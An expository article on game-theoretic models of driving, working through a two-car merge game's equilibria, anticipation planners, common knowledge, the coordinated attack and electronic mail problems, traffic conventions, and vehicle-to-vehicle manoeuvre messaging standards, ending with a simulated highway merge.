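# Nash equilibrium and anticipation in game-theoretic driving models, and coordination without common knowledge

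## Best responses and equilibria when two cars want one gap

Game-theoretic driving models describe traffic as a group of drivers whose best actions depend on one another. A driver can be a person or the software of an automated car. Engineers use the models to plan how automated cars move and to simulate the human traffic in which they test those cars. The standard example is a merge, where a car on a ramp and a car on the main road reach the same gap at about the same moment. The merging driver should go if the driver on the main road eases off, and wait otherwise. The driver on the main road, in turn, should ease off if the merging driver goes, and keep going otherwise. According to Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a merging model by Kita showed that such reasoning explains human merges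 better than a rule that drivers accept any gap above a fixed size.

Each driver's best action depends on what the other drivers do, and game-theoretic driving models handle this circularity in one of two ways. Some solve for a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions, one per driver, in which no driver would gain by changing only their own action. Others have each driver predict what the others will do and respond to that prediction.

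### A merge with four outcomes

Suppose two cars, A and B, approach one gap, and each driver chooses once, at the same moment, between Go and Yield. Each outcome gives each driver a payoff, a number that sums up time, comfort and safety. If one driver goes and the other yields, the one who goes gets 3 and the one who yields gets 1. If both yield, both lose time and get 0. If both go, they collide and each gets −20. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

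| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −20, −20 | 3, 1 |
| A yields | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The game resembles chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. In chicken, a player would rather see both swerve than swerve alone, but here each driver would rather yield to a car that goes than to one that also yields, because two waiting cars waste the gap.

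A best response is the action that is best for one driver, given what the others do or what that driver expects them to do. If B yields, A's best response is to go, for 3 instead of 0. If B goes, A's best response is to yield, for 1 instead of −20. So A cannot choose well without some view of what B will do. In some merges, one action is best whatever the other car does, and game theorists call that action dominant. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) gives an example in which a car gets 2 or 5 for yielding, depending on what the merging car does, and 1 or 3 for accelerating. Yielding is better in either case. The paper notes that dominant actions are rare in realistic traffic.

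Usually A will be unsure. Let p be the chance, in A's estimation, that B goes. Then A can expect the following:

- Going pays −20p + 3(1 − p), which is 3 − 23p.
- Yielding pays 1p + 0(1 − p), which is p.

Going is better for A only when 3 − 23p is greater than p, where p is the chance that B goes. This means p must be below 1/8, so A should wait even when 85% sure that B will yield. The threshold depends heavily on the crash payoff. If that payoff is −200 instead of −20, A should go only if p is below 1/68, about 1.5%.

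### Two pure equilibria and a mixed one

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one per driver, in which each action is a best response to the others. Checking the four cells of the table gives the equilibria of the merge. If A goes and B yields, A's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 by yielding, and B's would fall from 1 to −20 by going. Neither driver gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and by symmetry so is the case in which B goes and A yields. The other two cells are not equilibria. If both yield, either driver could raise their payoff from 0 to 3 by going, and if both go, either could raise it from −20 to 1 by yielding. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which the drivers do not randomize.

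There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver goes with a fixed probability. A driver is willing to randomize only if both actions have the same expected payoff, which, by the sum above, happens when the other driver goes with probability 1/8. In the mixed equilibrium, then, both drivers go with probability 1/8. Both go in 1.6% of cases, both yield in 76.6%, and exactly one car takes the gap in only 21.9%. Each driver gets 1/8 on average, less than the 1 that even the yielding driver gets in a pure equilibrium. A harsher crash penalty makes collisions rarer but stand-offs more common. At −200, both cars go about once in 4,600 merges and both yield 97% of the time.

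A mixed equilibrium can describe traffic even if no driver chooses at random. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that players whose payoffs vary slightly, in ways the others cannot see, can each act without randomizing and still produce nearly the frequencies of a mixed equilibrium. Drivers who differ a little in how hurried they are would fit that description.

The two pure equilibria are better for both drivers, but they raise the problem of equilibrium selection, which is how to choose one equilibrium when a game has several. Comparing total payoffs does not help, because the total is 4 in both. Rahmani and colleagues point out that "I yield, you go" and "you yield, I go" may both be equilibria of a driving game, and that choosing between them requires further assumptions about conventions or precedence.

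Suppose that no convention applies, and that each driver understands the game perfectly, works out the two pure equilibria and picks one by tossing a coin. In half of cases the drivers pick the same equilibrium and one car goes. In a quarter, each picks the equilibrium in which the other goes, so both yield. In the remaining quarter, each picks the equilibrium in which the other yields, so both go. The average payoff is −4 per driver, worse than if both had stopped. When the drivers act on different equilibria, the result is called an equilibrium mismatch. Mismatches also occur in much more complex games. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) reports collisions in most of the tested cases in which robots carried out plans from different equilibria without correcting them on the way.

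Both bad outcomes in the table have occurred in tests with physical cars. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, drove pairs of one-tenth-scale cars straight towards an intersection on crossing paths. Each car's controller considered a small set of accelerations, predicted both cars' motion over the next 1.5 seconds for every combination, and scored the result for speed, effort and closeness. When both cars solved for a Nash equilibrium and the starting conditions were symmetric, both stopped and stayed stopped. When one car started 1.2 metres from the crossing and the other 1.0 metre, they settled which would go first.

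Kataria and colleagues attribute the stand-off to the symmetric costs, but the way their algorithm breaks ties may also contribute. Each controller goes through its own candidate accelerations in order and keeps the first joint action with the lowest combined cost. If two mirror-image joint actions tie, each controller can choose the one in which its own car yields, so both cars yield.

Kataria and colleagues also tested a leader-follower model (a Stackelberg game), in which one driver commits first and expects the other to respond optimally. In the merge above, the leader chooses Go because the follower's best response is Yield, which gives the leader 3 instead of the 1 it would get by yielding. The scale cars passed in the expected order when one led and the other followed, stopped when both were followers, and collided when both were leaders. In a software simulation with two leaders,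 one car had given way, but the cars' centres came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, close enough for cars of that size to overlap. Kataria and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the real cars' estimates of position and speed. They list only one outcome per hardware configuration, so their results don't show how often such failures would occur.

### Solving for all the cars, or forecasting the others

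Real cars choose accelerations and steering angles many times a second, and both approaches extend to that setting. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Systematic Computational Framework for Modeling Multi-Agent Decision-Making at Micro Level*, a team at Ford, wrote the two in the same notation. Let aᵢ be the whole sequence of actions that driver i takes over the planning period, a₋ᵢ the sequences of everyone else, and s₀ the starting positions and speeds. Driver i's total payoff is Uᵢ(aᵢ | s₀, a₋ᵢ). A best response is the sequence aᵢ that makes this total as large as possible while a₋ᵢ stays fixed. The drivers are at a Nash equilibrium when, for every i at once,

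aᵢ* = argmax Uᵢ(aᵢ | s₀, a₋ᵢ*),

where the star marks the equilibrium sequences and "argmax" means the choice of aᵢ that gives the largest value.

Each driver's best plan depends on the other drivers' plans, so a solver has to compute all the plans together. One common method is iterated best response, which replaces each driver's plan in turn with the best response to the others' latest plans and stops when no plan changes. In the merge game, if both cars start with Yield and the solver updates A first, A switches to Go. B's best response to Go is Yield, so B keeps its plan, and the procedure stops because A has no reason to change again. If the solver updates B first, it stops at the other equilibrium, where B goes and A yields. The order of the updates, which has nothing to do with the road, therefore decides which car takes the gap. If the solver updates both cars at the same time, it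 never stops, because the plans alternate between both cars yielding and both going.

Dai and colleagues compare the iterations to a negotiation in which the drivers work out one another's intentions. But the iterations run inside a computer, and the cars benefit from them only if they all act on the same result. If they do, their coordination is explicit, meaning that a shared computation, a message exchange or a central controller fixes all the drivers' actions together.

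Anticipation is a driver's forecast of what others will do over the next few seconds, made without solving the joint game. Dai and colleagues build a planner around it, modelled on how people drive. The planner reads the positions and speeds of nearby cars and projects each car's motion along one or more plausible paths, for instance by assuming that a car which has begun to cross the lane line will complete the lane change. It scores each action its own car could take now against those paths, counting the worst collision risk in the period and planning for the most dangerous path if there are several. It then carries out the best action for a single time step, typically 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and plans again from the new situation, a method called replanning or receding-horizon control. A look-ahead of one to three seconds worked well in their experience. With a much longer one, assumptions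 about what the other cars will do dominate the decision and are no longer credible.

In the merge, A might see B holding a steady speed, forecast that B will take the gap, and slow down. If B has slowed by the next time step, A's forecast changes and A can go. This is called implicit coordination, because the drivers don't exchange messages or solve a joint problem, but their actions may come to fit as each watches and anticipates the other. They get the information from each other's motion. For example, a slight deceleration can signal an intention to yield (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)*).

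The approaches differ most in what the planner must have before it starts.

| | Solving for an equilibrium | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and speeds of nearby cars | needed | needed |
| Own payoffs | needed | needed |
| Other drivers' payoffs | needed | not needed |
| A rule for forecasting the others | not needed, since the solution contains their actions | needed |
| Result | a plan for every car over the whole period | one action for one car, for the next time step |

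Cars that solve a game can replan, just as cars that anticipate do. Kataria and colleagues' scale cars re-solved their game a hundred times a second but still came to a lasting halt, because each new game was as symmetric as the last. Anticipation can fail in a similar way if A and B are mirror images and use the same forecasting rule. Each sees the other holding speed and slows down. A moment later each sees the other slowing, and both may speed up again, just as the solver's plans switch back and forth when it updates both at once. With more cautious forecasts, both cars may simply stop. A small difference in distance or speed can end the pattern, as 20 centimetres did at the model intersection.

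*JPPD* (2026), a paper on robots that move among obstacles, points out another drawback of fixed forecasts. When prediction comes before planning, as it usually does, the robot's own candidate plan no longer changes the forecast. A merging car that forecasts steady speed from B will not consider that B might ease off if it edged towards the lane. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes planners of this type as overly conservative. It finds the opposite fault in planners that optimise everyone's motion jointly, which often assume that the others will comply and so become overconfident. Either fault can lead to the wrong choice in the merge game, where a few percentage points in the estimate of p separate a justified Go from a reckless one.

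### Knowing what a driver wants and knowing what a driver will do

Solving for an equilibrium requires everyone's payoffs, which are usually assumed to be common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late but may think that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, they all know that they all know.

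Dai and colleagues doubt that drivers' payoffs could be common knowledge in mixed traffic, where preferences and destinations are private. They think the assumption can perhaps hold only when every car is automated and a central controller computes the solution.

Suppose drivers A and B both know the payoff table for the merge. A knows that B wants to go if A yields and to yield if A goes, and B knows that A has the same preferences. Neither knows what the other will do, because the table supports two equilibria equally well, one in which A goes and B yields and one in which B goes and A yields. A should go only if A expects B to yield, and B will yield only if B expects A to go. So A needs a view of B's expectations, which depend on B's view of A's expectations, and so on. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes the same regress for a couple separated in a department store, who want only to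 find each other but must still guess which floor the other will search.

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) places two automated cars in a constrained space, where each knows the other's destination. The game still has more than one Nash equilibrium, and the planners the paper compares differ only in how they select one.

The reverse case, where A can predict B's action without knowing B's payoffs, is much easier. If A can see that B has braked too hard to reach the gap in time, then p is close to 0 and A should go, whatever B's reason for braking. Knowing what other drivers want helps only to the extent that it narrows down what they will do. It does so in Lin and Tian's example, where one car has a dominant action that anyone who knows its payoffs can predict. In the Go/Yield merge it narrows nothing down, and whether the two drivers reach an equilibrium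 depends on what each believes about the other's action and on where that belief comes from. On a public road, an automated car has no direct access to other drivers' intentions or planned manoeuvres, so it has to infer them from motion, context and the traffic rules, as Rahmani and colleagues describe.

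## What drivers must know about each other to play an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) prove in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* that players can reach a Nash equilibrium with much less than common knowledge, especially when there are only two of them. Game theorists had long assumed that common knowledge was necessary. The assumption seems natural, since A goes because B yields, B yields because A goes, and so on without end. Aumann and Brandenburger list more than a dozen works that link equilibrium to common knowledge, and admit that they had both made the same link in their own earlier writing.

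### What two drivers need to know

Two drivers' choices form a Nash equilibrium if each driver is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the other will do. A rational driver chooses the best action given their beliefs, and because these beliefs are correct, each choice is a best response to what the other driver actually does.

In the Go/Yield merge, this means that if A knows that B will yield, and B knows that A will go, they are at an equilibrium. A doesn't need to know B's payoffs, whether B is rational, or whether B has any idea what A will do. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which two players know each other's actions and play an equilibrium, although one of them thinks there is an even chance that the other is irrational. Dai and colleagues doubted that drivers' payoffs could be common knowledge in mixed traffic, but this doesn't rule out equilibrium play.

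A driver at a merge rarely knows what the other driver will do. The driver has a conjecture, which is a player's belief about what the other players will do, usually with some probability attached. Aumann and Brandenburger's main result for two players is that if the payoffs, the rationality of both players and both conjectures are mutual knowledge, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The merge shows why. Let p be the chance that A gives to B going, and q the chance that B gives to A going. Suppose p is 5% and B knows it. Going is A's best response whenever p is below 1/8, so B, who knows A's payoffs and knows that A is rational, is certain that A will go. That makes q 100%, and B's best response is to yield. But A can work this out too, so A cannot still think that there is a 5% chance of B going. The conjecture has to fall to zero. If we run the same check on every pair of values,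 only three survive:

- p = 0 and q = 1, where both expect A to go and B to yield
- p = 1 and q = 0, where both expect the reverse
- p = q = 1/8, where each thinks that the other will probably yield

These are the game's three equilibria, stated as beliefs. In the third case, both drivers might still go and collide, even though their conjectures are in equilibrium.

It is a strong assumption that one person knows another's conjecture, but Aumann and Brandenburger think it can hold. Their example is a woman buying a car who knows which statistics about customers the salesman relies on. Two carmakers would be in a similar position if they programmed their cars with the same published data on merging and each knew that the other used it.

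With three or more players the conditions are stricter. The players must have a common prior, which means that their probability estimates differ only because their information differs. They must also have common knowledge of one another's conjectures. One reason is that two drivers can disagree about a third, but Aumann and Brandenburger show that play can fail to be an equilibrium even when they agree. In their example, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A third player can bet on a match, which pays 3 or nothing, or take a safe 2. In equilibrium the first two choose at random, so a match has a 50% chance, the bet is worth 1.5, and the third player should take the safe 2. But the third player can believe, given their information, that a match has a 75% chance, which makes the bet worth 2.25. The third player then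 bets, and the result is not an equilibrium, even though all three know one another's conjectures and agree that heads and tails are equally likely for each of the first two. In traffic, the third player would be a driver who wrongly expects two cars ahead to act alike.

Adding more levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows" does not help in that example unless the levels never end. So a planner that solves one game for a whole stretch of motorway relies on much stronger assumptions about the drivers than a planner for two cars does. However, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and players can happen to play an equilibrium without knowing much about one another.

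### Rational drivers can reach all four outcomes

Suppose the drivers have common knowledge of the payoffs and of each other's rationality, but know nothing about each other's conjectures. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently concluded that such players could take any rationalizable action. An action is rationalizable if a player can justify it with a chain of beliefs in which everyone acts rationally. A combination of rationalizable actions is not always a Nash equilibrium.

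In the merge, A can justify going by expecting B to yield. A can explain why B would yield by supposing that B expects A to go, and can explain that expectation by supposing that B thinks A expects B to yield. This returns to A's original expectation, so the reasoning can repeat forever without contradiction. A can justify yielding in the same way, by expecting B to go because B expects A to yield. B can use the same reasoning to justify either action. All four cells of the payoff table are therefore rationalizable, including the crash. Two rational drivers with common knowledge of what each other wants can both go without either making an error in reasoning.

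In some games, common knowledge of rationality is enough to determine what the players will do, because everyone can rule out the actions that no rational player would choose and then repeat the reasoning on the game that remains. In Lin and Tian's merge, one car has a dominant action, so after one round of elimination the other car only has to choose its best response to that action. In the Go/Yield game, neither action can be ruled out this way.

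Bernheim concluded that an equilibrium depends on restrictions on what players expect, and that whether they are plausible is a question of psychology. He was most convinced by the case in which players first talk and agree on an equilibrium, because each then has a reason to expect the other to keep to it. Automated cars could communicate by radio, which would seem to solve the problem.

### Two cars and an unreliable radio

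The coordinated attack problem is a classic computer science puzzle about reaching agreement over an unreliable channel. Two generals camp on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, and a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, used the problem to show what communication can and cannot do.

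Two automated cars could face the same problem. Suppose car A can merge ahead of car B only if A accelerates at the moment B brakes. If A accelerates alone, the cars collide. If B brakes alone, a lorry close behind may hit it. If neither acts, both lose some time but stay safe. The cars have radios, but any message may fail to arrive. Each car will act only if certain that the other will too.

Car A sends car B the message "go at noon". A cannot tell whether the message arrived, so A will not act without a confirmation. B receives the message and sends a confirmation, but B cannot tell whether the confirmation arrived, and B knows that A will not act without it. So A must confirm the confirmation, and then A has the same doubt. However many messages arrive, the car that sent the last one cannot tell whether it arrived.

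Halpern and Moses prove that no cleverer scheme would work. Suppose one did, and that it needed at least a certain number of messages to arrive before the cars would act. The car that sends the last of these acts without knowing whether it arrived, so it would act even if the message were lost. Since the scheme guarantees that the cars act together, the other car would act too. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the scheme needed it. The number of messages needed must then be zero, but cars that have exchanged no messages have no plan to act on, so under a scheme that must never fail, neither car ever acts.

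The proof is connected to common knowledge because, under a scheme that guarantees joint action, the cars would have common knowledge of the action whenever they acted. Common knowledge has infinitely many levels, and each message adds at most one, such as "A knows that B knows". Halpern and Moses show more generally that when messages can fail, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without it.

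Even a perfectly reliable radio can fail to give two cars common knowledge. If every message arrives either instantly or after exactly 20 milliseconds, and the cars can't tell which, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another 20 milliseconds. After one second the cars have 50 levels, but common knowledge requires all of them, and they never get there. The uncertainty about the delay causes this, and a common clock solves it. If A writes the sending time into the message, then 20 milliseconds after that time both cars know that it has arrived, each knows that the other knows, and so on.

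Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, argue that the problem with delays lies in the definition of common knowledge, which requires everyone to know at the same instant. Taken strictly, this means that two people who shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of it, because their brains register the handshake at slightly different times. Gonczarowski and Moses instead define common knowledge by what each person knows at a particular event. When A sends a message, A knows that B will know its content on receiving it, B then knows that A knew this on sending it, and so on. A letter carried by pigeon creates common knowledge in this sense even if it takes seven or eight hours, provided that pigeons always arrive. This definition solves the problem of delays, but not the problem of messages that may never arrive.

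On a road, the impossibility result matters only if the cars must always act together or not at all. Halpern and Moses point out that generals could manage with a scheme that works with high probability. With cars, acting alone is often dangerous for only one of them. If there is no lorry behind B, then B loses only a little time by braking alone, and two messages are enough. A asks for the gap, B accepts and starts to open it, and A moves only after receiving the acceptance. If the acceptance doesn't arrive, B has opened a gap that A doesn't use, and nobody gets hurt.

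### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a game in which players who weigh probabilities still fail to coordinate, however many confirmations get through. This suggests that the difficulty in the coordinated attack problem can arise even when players don't demand certainty, and that a few confirmations may not be enough for drivers who weigh probabilities.

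Rubinstein's game can be restated for two automated cars, each of which can hold its lane or move over. In ordinary traffic it is best for both to hold, and if there is a blockage ahead it is best for both to move. Only car 1 can see whether there is a blockage, and a car that moves alone gets hit. The game requires that the loss from moving alone be larger than the gain from coordinating, and that the unusual situation be less likely than the ordinary one. Here the chance of a blockage is 1 in 4, and the payoffs are on the scale of the merge game.

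| | Ordinary traffic | Blockage ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 each | 0 each |
| Both move | 0 each | 3 each |
| One car moves alone | −20 for that car, 0 for the other | −20 for that car, 0 for the other |

If car 1 sees a blockage, its radio sends a message to car 2. Car 2's radio confirms automatically, car 1's radio confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message fails. Each message has a 1% chance of failing, so the radios send about 100 messages on average. Each car knows only how many messages its own radio has sent. In ordinary traffic, car 1 sends nothing and holds its lane. Starting from that case, the cars' choices can be worked out for each successive number of messages.

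1. Suppose car 2 has received nothing. Either there is no blockage, or there is one and the first message failed. The first explanation is more than 99% likely, and in that case car 1 is holding. If car 2 moved, it would almost certainly move alone, so it holds.
2. Suppose car 1 has seen a blockage and sent one message, but received no confirmation. Either its message failed, which has a chance of 1%, or the message arrived and the confirmation failed, which has a chance of 0.99%. So it is slightly more likely than not, at 50.25%, that car 2 received nothing and is holding, as step 1 showed. Even if car 2 would move in the other case, moving is worth at most 0.4975 × 3 − 0.5025 × 20, or about −8.6. Holding is worth 0, so car 1 holds.
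3. Suppose car 2 has received the first message and confirmed it, but heard nothing further. Either its confirmation failed, and then car 1 is in the position of step 2 and holds, or car 1's next message failed. The odds are the same as before, so car 2 holds.

The same argument applies at every later step, so both cars hold no matter how many messages have arrived. After 100 messages, both know about the blockage, each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still act as if they had never communicated. If they had common knowledge of the blockage, moving together would be an equilibrium.

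The confirmations cause the failure, and both cars do better with less information about each other. Suppose car 1's radio sends a single message and nobody confirms it. Car 1 then expects the message to arrive with a 99% chance. If car 2 moves whenever it receives the message, moving is worth 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 20 = 2.77 to car 1, which is much better than holding. Car 2 does best to move if the message arrives and to hold if it doesn't, so the cars coordinate in 99% of blockages. With confirmations, if car 1 gets no reply, the chance that its own message failed jumps from 1% to about 50%.

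Later work examines how far this failure extends. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way, so neither is a step behind the other, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. *Faulty Communication*, however, finds that Rubinstein's result still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and for larger groups that meet publicly but never all at once. How players get their information seems to matter more than how many levels of knowledge they have.

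### Confidence instead of certainty

In their 1989 paper "Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs", Dov Monderer and Dov Samet made this observation precise by replacing "knows" with "believes with probability at least p". A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes it to that degree, and so on.

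In the blockage game, a car should move if the chance that the other car also moves is above 20/23, or about 87%. With a single message, the cars have common 99%-belief in the blockage whenever the message arrives, because car 2 is certain of the blockage and car 1 is 99% sure that car 2 has received the message. Since 99% is above 87%, they can coordinate. With automatic confirmations, there is always a car that thinks its last message was more likely lost than received, and the common belief never gets above 50%.

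As in the merge, a worse crash requires more confidence. If the penalty for moving alone is 300 instead of 20, each car needs to be just over 99% sure, so a single message with a 1% failure rate is not quite enough. Sending it twice would cut the failure rate to 0.01% if the copies failed independently, but a lorry between the cars can block both.

Drivers who can see each other gain confidence without exchanging messages. Halpern and Moses, following Clark and Marshall, explain that people can come to have common knowledge by being present together at an event, such as a public announcement, or by belonging to the same community, such as licensed drivers, who all know what a red light means. Two drivers who arrive at opposite ends of a narrow bridge in daylight each see the other, and each sees the other looking. They still lack common knowledge under the strict definition, because they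 don't notice each other at exactly the same instant, but they are confident enough at every level to act.

A parked van, heavy rain or glare can quickly make a driver doubt that the other driver can see them, even when they can see the other car. An automated car makes the doubt worse because looking at the person in the driver's seat does not reveal whether the car's sensors have detected anything.

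### Conventions and right of way

The drivers at the bridge can see each other and still not know who should go first. Common knowledge of the situation does not settle which of two equilibria they will play, but shared expectations can. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people often coordinate by picking an option that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. Bernheim uses Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. New Yorkers tend to choose Grand Central Station, and tourists the Empire State Building. If a New Yorker must meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, no place stands out for both.

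A convention gives people a lasting expectation of what others will do. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described conventions as solutions to recurring coordination problems. Everyone in a group follows the same pattern, expects the others to follow it, and wants to follow it as long as they do, although another pattern would have worked too. Driving on the right is the standard example. Lewis also required all this to be common knowledge in the group, a term he gave its modern meaning.

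Right of way is a convention that picks one equilibrium for each kind of encounter. If merging traffic must give way, A, on the ramp, should expect B to go, and B should expect A to yield. The rule changes the drivers' conjectures but not their payoffs or what they know about each other's preferences.

The 1/8 threshold from the merge game applies to both drivers, but the rule must be much more reliable for B to go than for A to wait. A should wait if the chance that B will insist on priority is more than 1/8, whereas B should go only if more than seven in eight merging drivers obey the rule. With the harsher crash payoff of −200, B needs 98.5% of them to obey, so if only 90% do, B's best choice is to slow down for a car that will most likely give way. Both cars then usually end up waiting. This may be why drivers with priority often slow down next to a car that looks hesitant.

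Whether a convention needs common knowledge is disputed. Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result is that two drivers who each know what the other will do are at an equilibrium, even if neither has thought about the other's expectations. A driver can learn from experience that cars on the main road don't stop, without forming any view about what their drivers think. *Common Knowledge and the Theory of Interaction* reverses Lewis's order of explanation by starting from conventional behaviour and using it to explain how people come to have common knowledge. This seems closer to the truth for drivers, since most learn local traffic habits by watching other drivers.

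### When preferences are private

In the examples so far, both drivers know the payoff table. In practice, A doesn't know whether B is in a hurry or how well B's brakes work. In 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi showed how to analyse games in which players lack such information. In these games, called Bayesian games, each player has a type, which contains whatever that player knows privately, including their payoffs. Each player knows their own type and assigns probabilities to the other players' types. At an equilibrium, every type of every player chooses a best response, given those probabilities.

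Suppose some vehicles on the main road are heavily loaded lorries that cannot slow down in time, and A can't tell from the ramp which ones they are. Such a lorry's best action is to go, whatever A does. If these lorries make up 20% of the traffic, A should yield, because the chance that B goes is at least 20% and A's limit is 12.5%. The other drivers on the main road can work this out, so they go as well. Private information has removed one of the two pure equilibria and settled who goes first. If only 5% of vehicles are such lorries, both pure equilibria remain, and who goes first is again unsettled.

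The example also shows that the drivers must still share an estimate of how common loaded lorries are. The ordinary driver on the main road goes because they expect A to think that loaded lorries are common. If A thinks that loaded lorries make up only 5% of traffic, A may go too, and the cars collide. Harsanyi's method does not require players to know one another's payoffs, but the standard version assumes that the probabilities are common knowledge. The economist Robert Wilson objected to this kind of assumption in 1987, in a passage that Gonczarowski and Moses quote. He thought game theory did well when it treated the rules of trade as common knowledge, but badly when it treated one person's estimate of another's preferences that way. The same objection seems to apply to traffic, because drivers have good reason to assume that others know the rules of the road but little reason to assume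 that others share their estimate of how many people are in a hurry.

### Manoeuvre messages between cars

Engineers have been working on radio messages that let cars explicitly coordinate a lane change or a merge. Earlier systems mostly shared information such as positions and hazards. *AutoMCM* (Mizutani, Tsukada and Esaki, 2021) presents a protocol of seven messages that self-driving cars can use to coordinate their plans as well.

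Two standards bodies have taken up the task. In the United States, SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) defines use cases, system requirements and sets of messages for coordination between vehicles. The March 2023 edition was still current in 2026. In Europe, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), which lists potential requirements for a future standard. It accompanies a specification of the service itself, numbered TS 103 561.

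ETSI sorts the messages into four classes, which ask progressively more of the cars that receive them.

| Class | What it does |
|---|---|
| Status-sharing | Cars broadcast where they are and how fast they are going |
| Intent-sharing | Cars also broadcast what they plan to do |
| Agreement-seeking | A car proposes a joint manoeuvre and the others respond |
| Prescriptive | An authorised sender tells other vehicles what to do |

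The messages can come from another vehicle, roadside equipment or a central system. ETSI's use cases include lane changes, highway merges, toll barriers and intersections.

Sharing intentions and seeking agreement handle failed messages very differently. If A announces "I am going" and goes, but the message fails to arrive, B may go too. The current edition of ETSI's *5G; Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2025) requires mobile networks to deliver messages for cooperative collision avoidance between vehicles within 10 milliseconds with 99.99% reliability. If one message in 10,000 failed and each failure led to a collision, announcing and going would be worthwhile only if a collision cost less than about 10,000 times what A gained. If A's time is worth $20 an hour and going first saves five seconds, the gain is about three cents and the limit is about $280, which even a minor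 collision can easily exceed.

If A asks first, a failed message does much less damage. A moves only after receiving B's acceptance, so a lost request or a lost reply leaves A waiting on the ramp. This works only if A treats silence as a refusal. In either case, A then has to merge as it would have done without a radio. ETSI reserves the prescriptive class, where the sender instructs instead of asking, for police, rescue services, winter road maintenance and other senders with special permission from an authority.

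B also needs to know whether A has received the acceptance, or B may hold open a gap that nobody will use. In the generals' problem, this need leads to an endless series of confirmations of confirmations. ETSI avoids the regress by relying on cooperative awareness messages, which vehicles broadcast anyway to report their own movement. Once two cars have agreed on a manoeuvre, it shows up in these broadcasts, and ETSI regards them as an implicit acknowledgement. If B has accepted, B's next few broadcasts will show it slowing down, and A's will show it speeding up, so each car can check that the other is carrying out the agreement. Neither car has to wait for a particular reply, so a single lost broadcast matters little.

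The radio channel limits how much cars can share about their plans. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues simulated rules for how often cars should send their planned movements. They found that congestion control, which makes cars send less when the channel is busy, can significantly affect the coordination of manoeuvres. The channel is likely to be busiest in dense traffic, where merging is also hardest.

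None of this helps with cars that lack a compatible radio, as most cars do today. When an automated car meets one, it and the other car's human driver must each infer the other's intentions from motion.

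## One highway merge solved by equilibrium and by anticipation

Dai and colleagues solved one highway merge with two programs. The first, betaNash, computes a Nash equilibrium for the two cars together. The second, adaptiveSeek, is an anticipating planner that they modelled on human driving.

### The road and the two starting positions

Two lanes run in the same direction, and a barrier blocks the lower lane at x = 0. One car starts in each lane, both travelling at the speed limit of 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h). The simulation covers 8 seconds in 40 steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step, each car picks an acceleration and a steering angle, and a simplified model of a car with front-wheel steering converts these choices into motion.

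Dai and colleagues tried two starting positions:

- In the staggered start, the car in the blocked lane is 80 metres from the barrier and the car in the open lane is 90 metres from it.
- In the level start, both cars are 80 metres from it.

At its starting speed, the car in the blocked lane would reach the barrier after about 2.6 seconds. It has to move into the open lane ahead of the other car (a front merge) or behind it (a rear merge). Dai and colleagues expected a front merge from the staggered start and a rear merge from the level start, but they did not program either into the cars. They left enough time and space for both cars to avoid a crash.

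### The utility function and its risk premium

At each step, a car's utility score is a weighted sum of eight terms. Its total is the sum of its 40 scores. Both cars use the same weights.

| Term | Weight | Effect on one step's score |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | Adds up to 1, reached at 31 m/s |
| Change in acceleration since the last step | −0.01 | Grows with the square of the change |
| Change in steering since the last step | −1.5 | Grows with the square of the change |
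| Harsh acceleration or braking | −1 | Near zero up to 4 m/s² of acceleration or 5 m/s² of braking, then about 15 for each further m/s² |
| Distance from the middle of a lane | −0.3 | Costs 0.3 at most |
| Leaving the road | −24 | Reaches half its full size when the whole car is off the road |
| Nearness to the barrier | −20 | Reaches half its full size 5 metres before the barrier |
| Nearness to the other car | −14 | Reaches half its full size when the cars' centres are 10 metres apart in the same lane |

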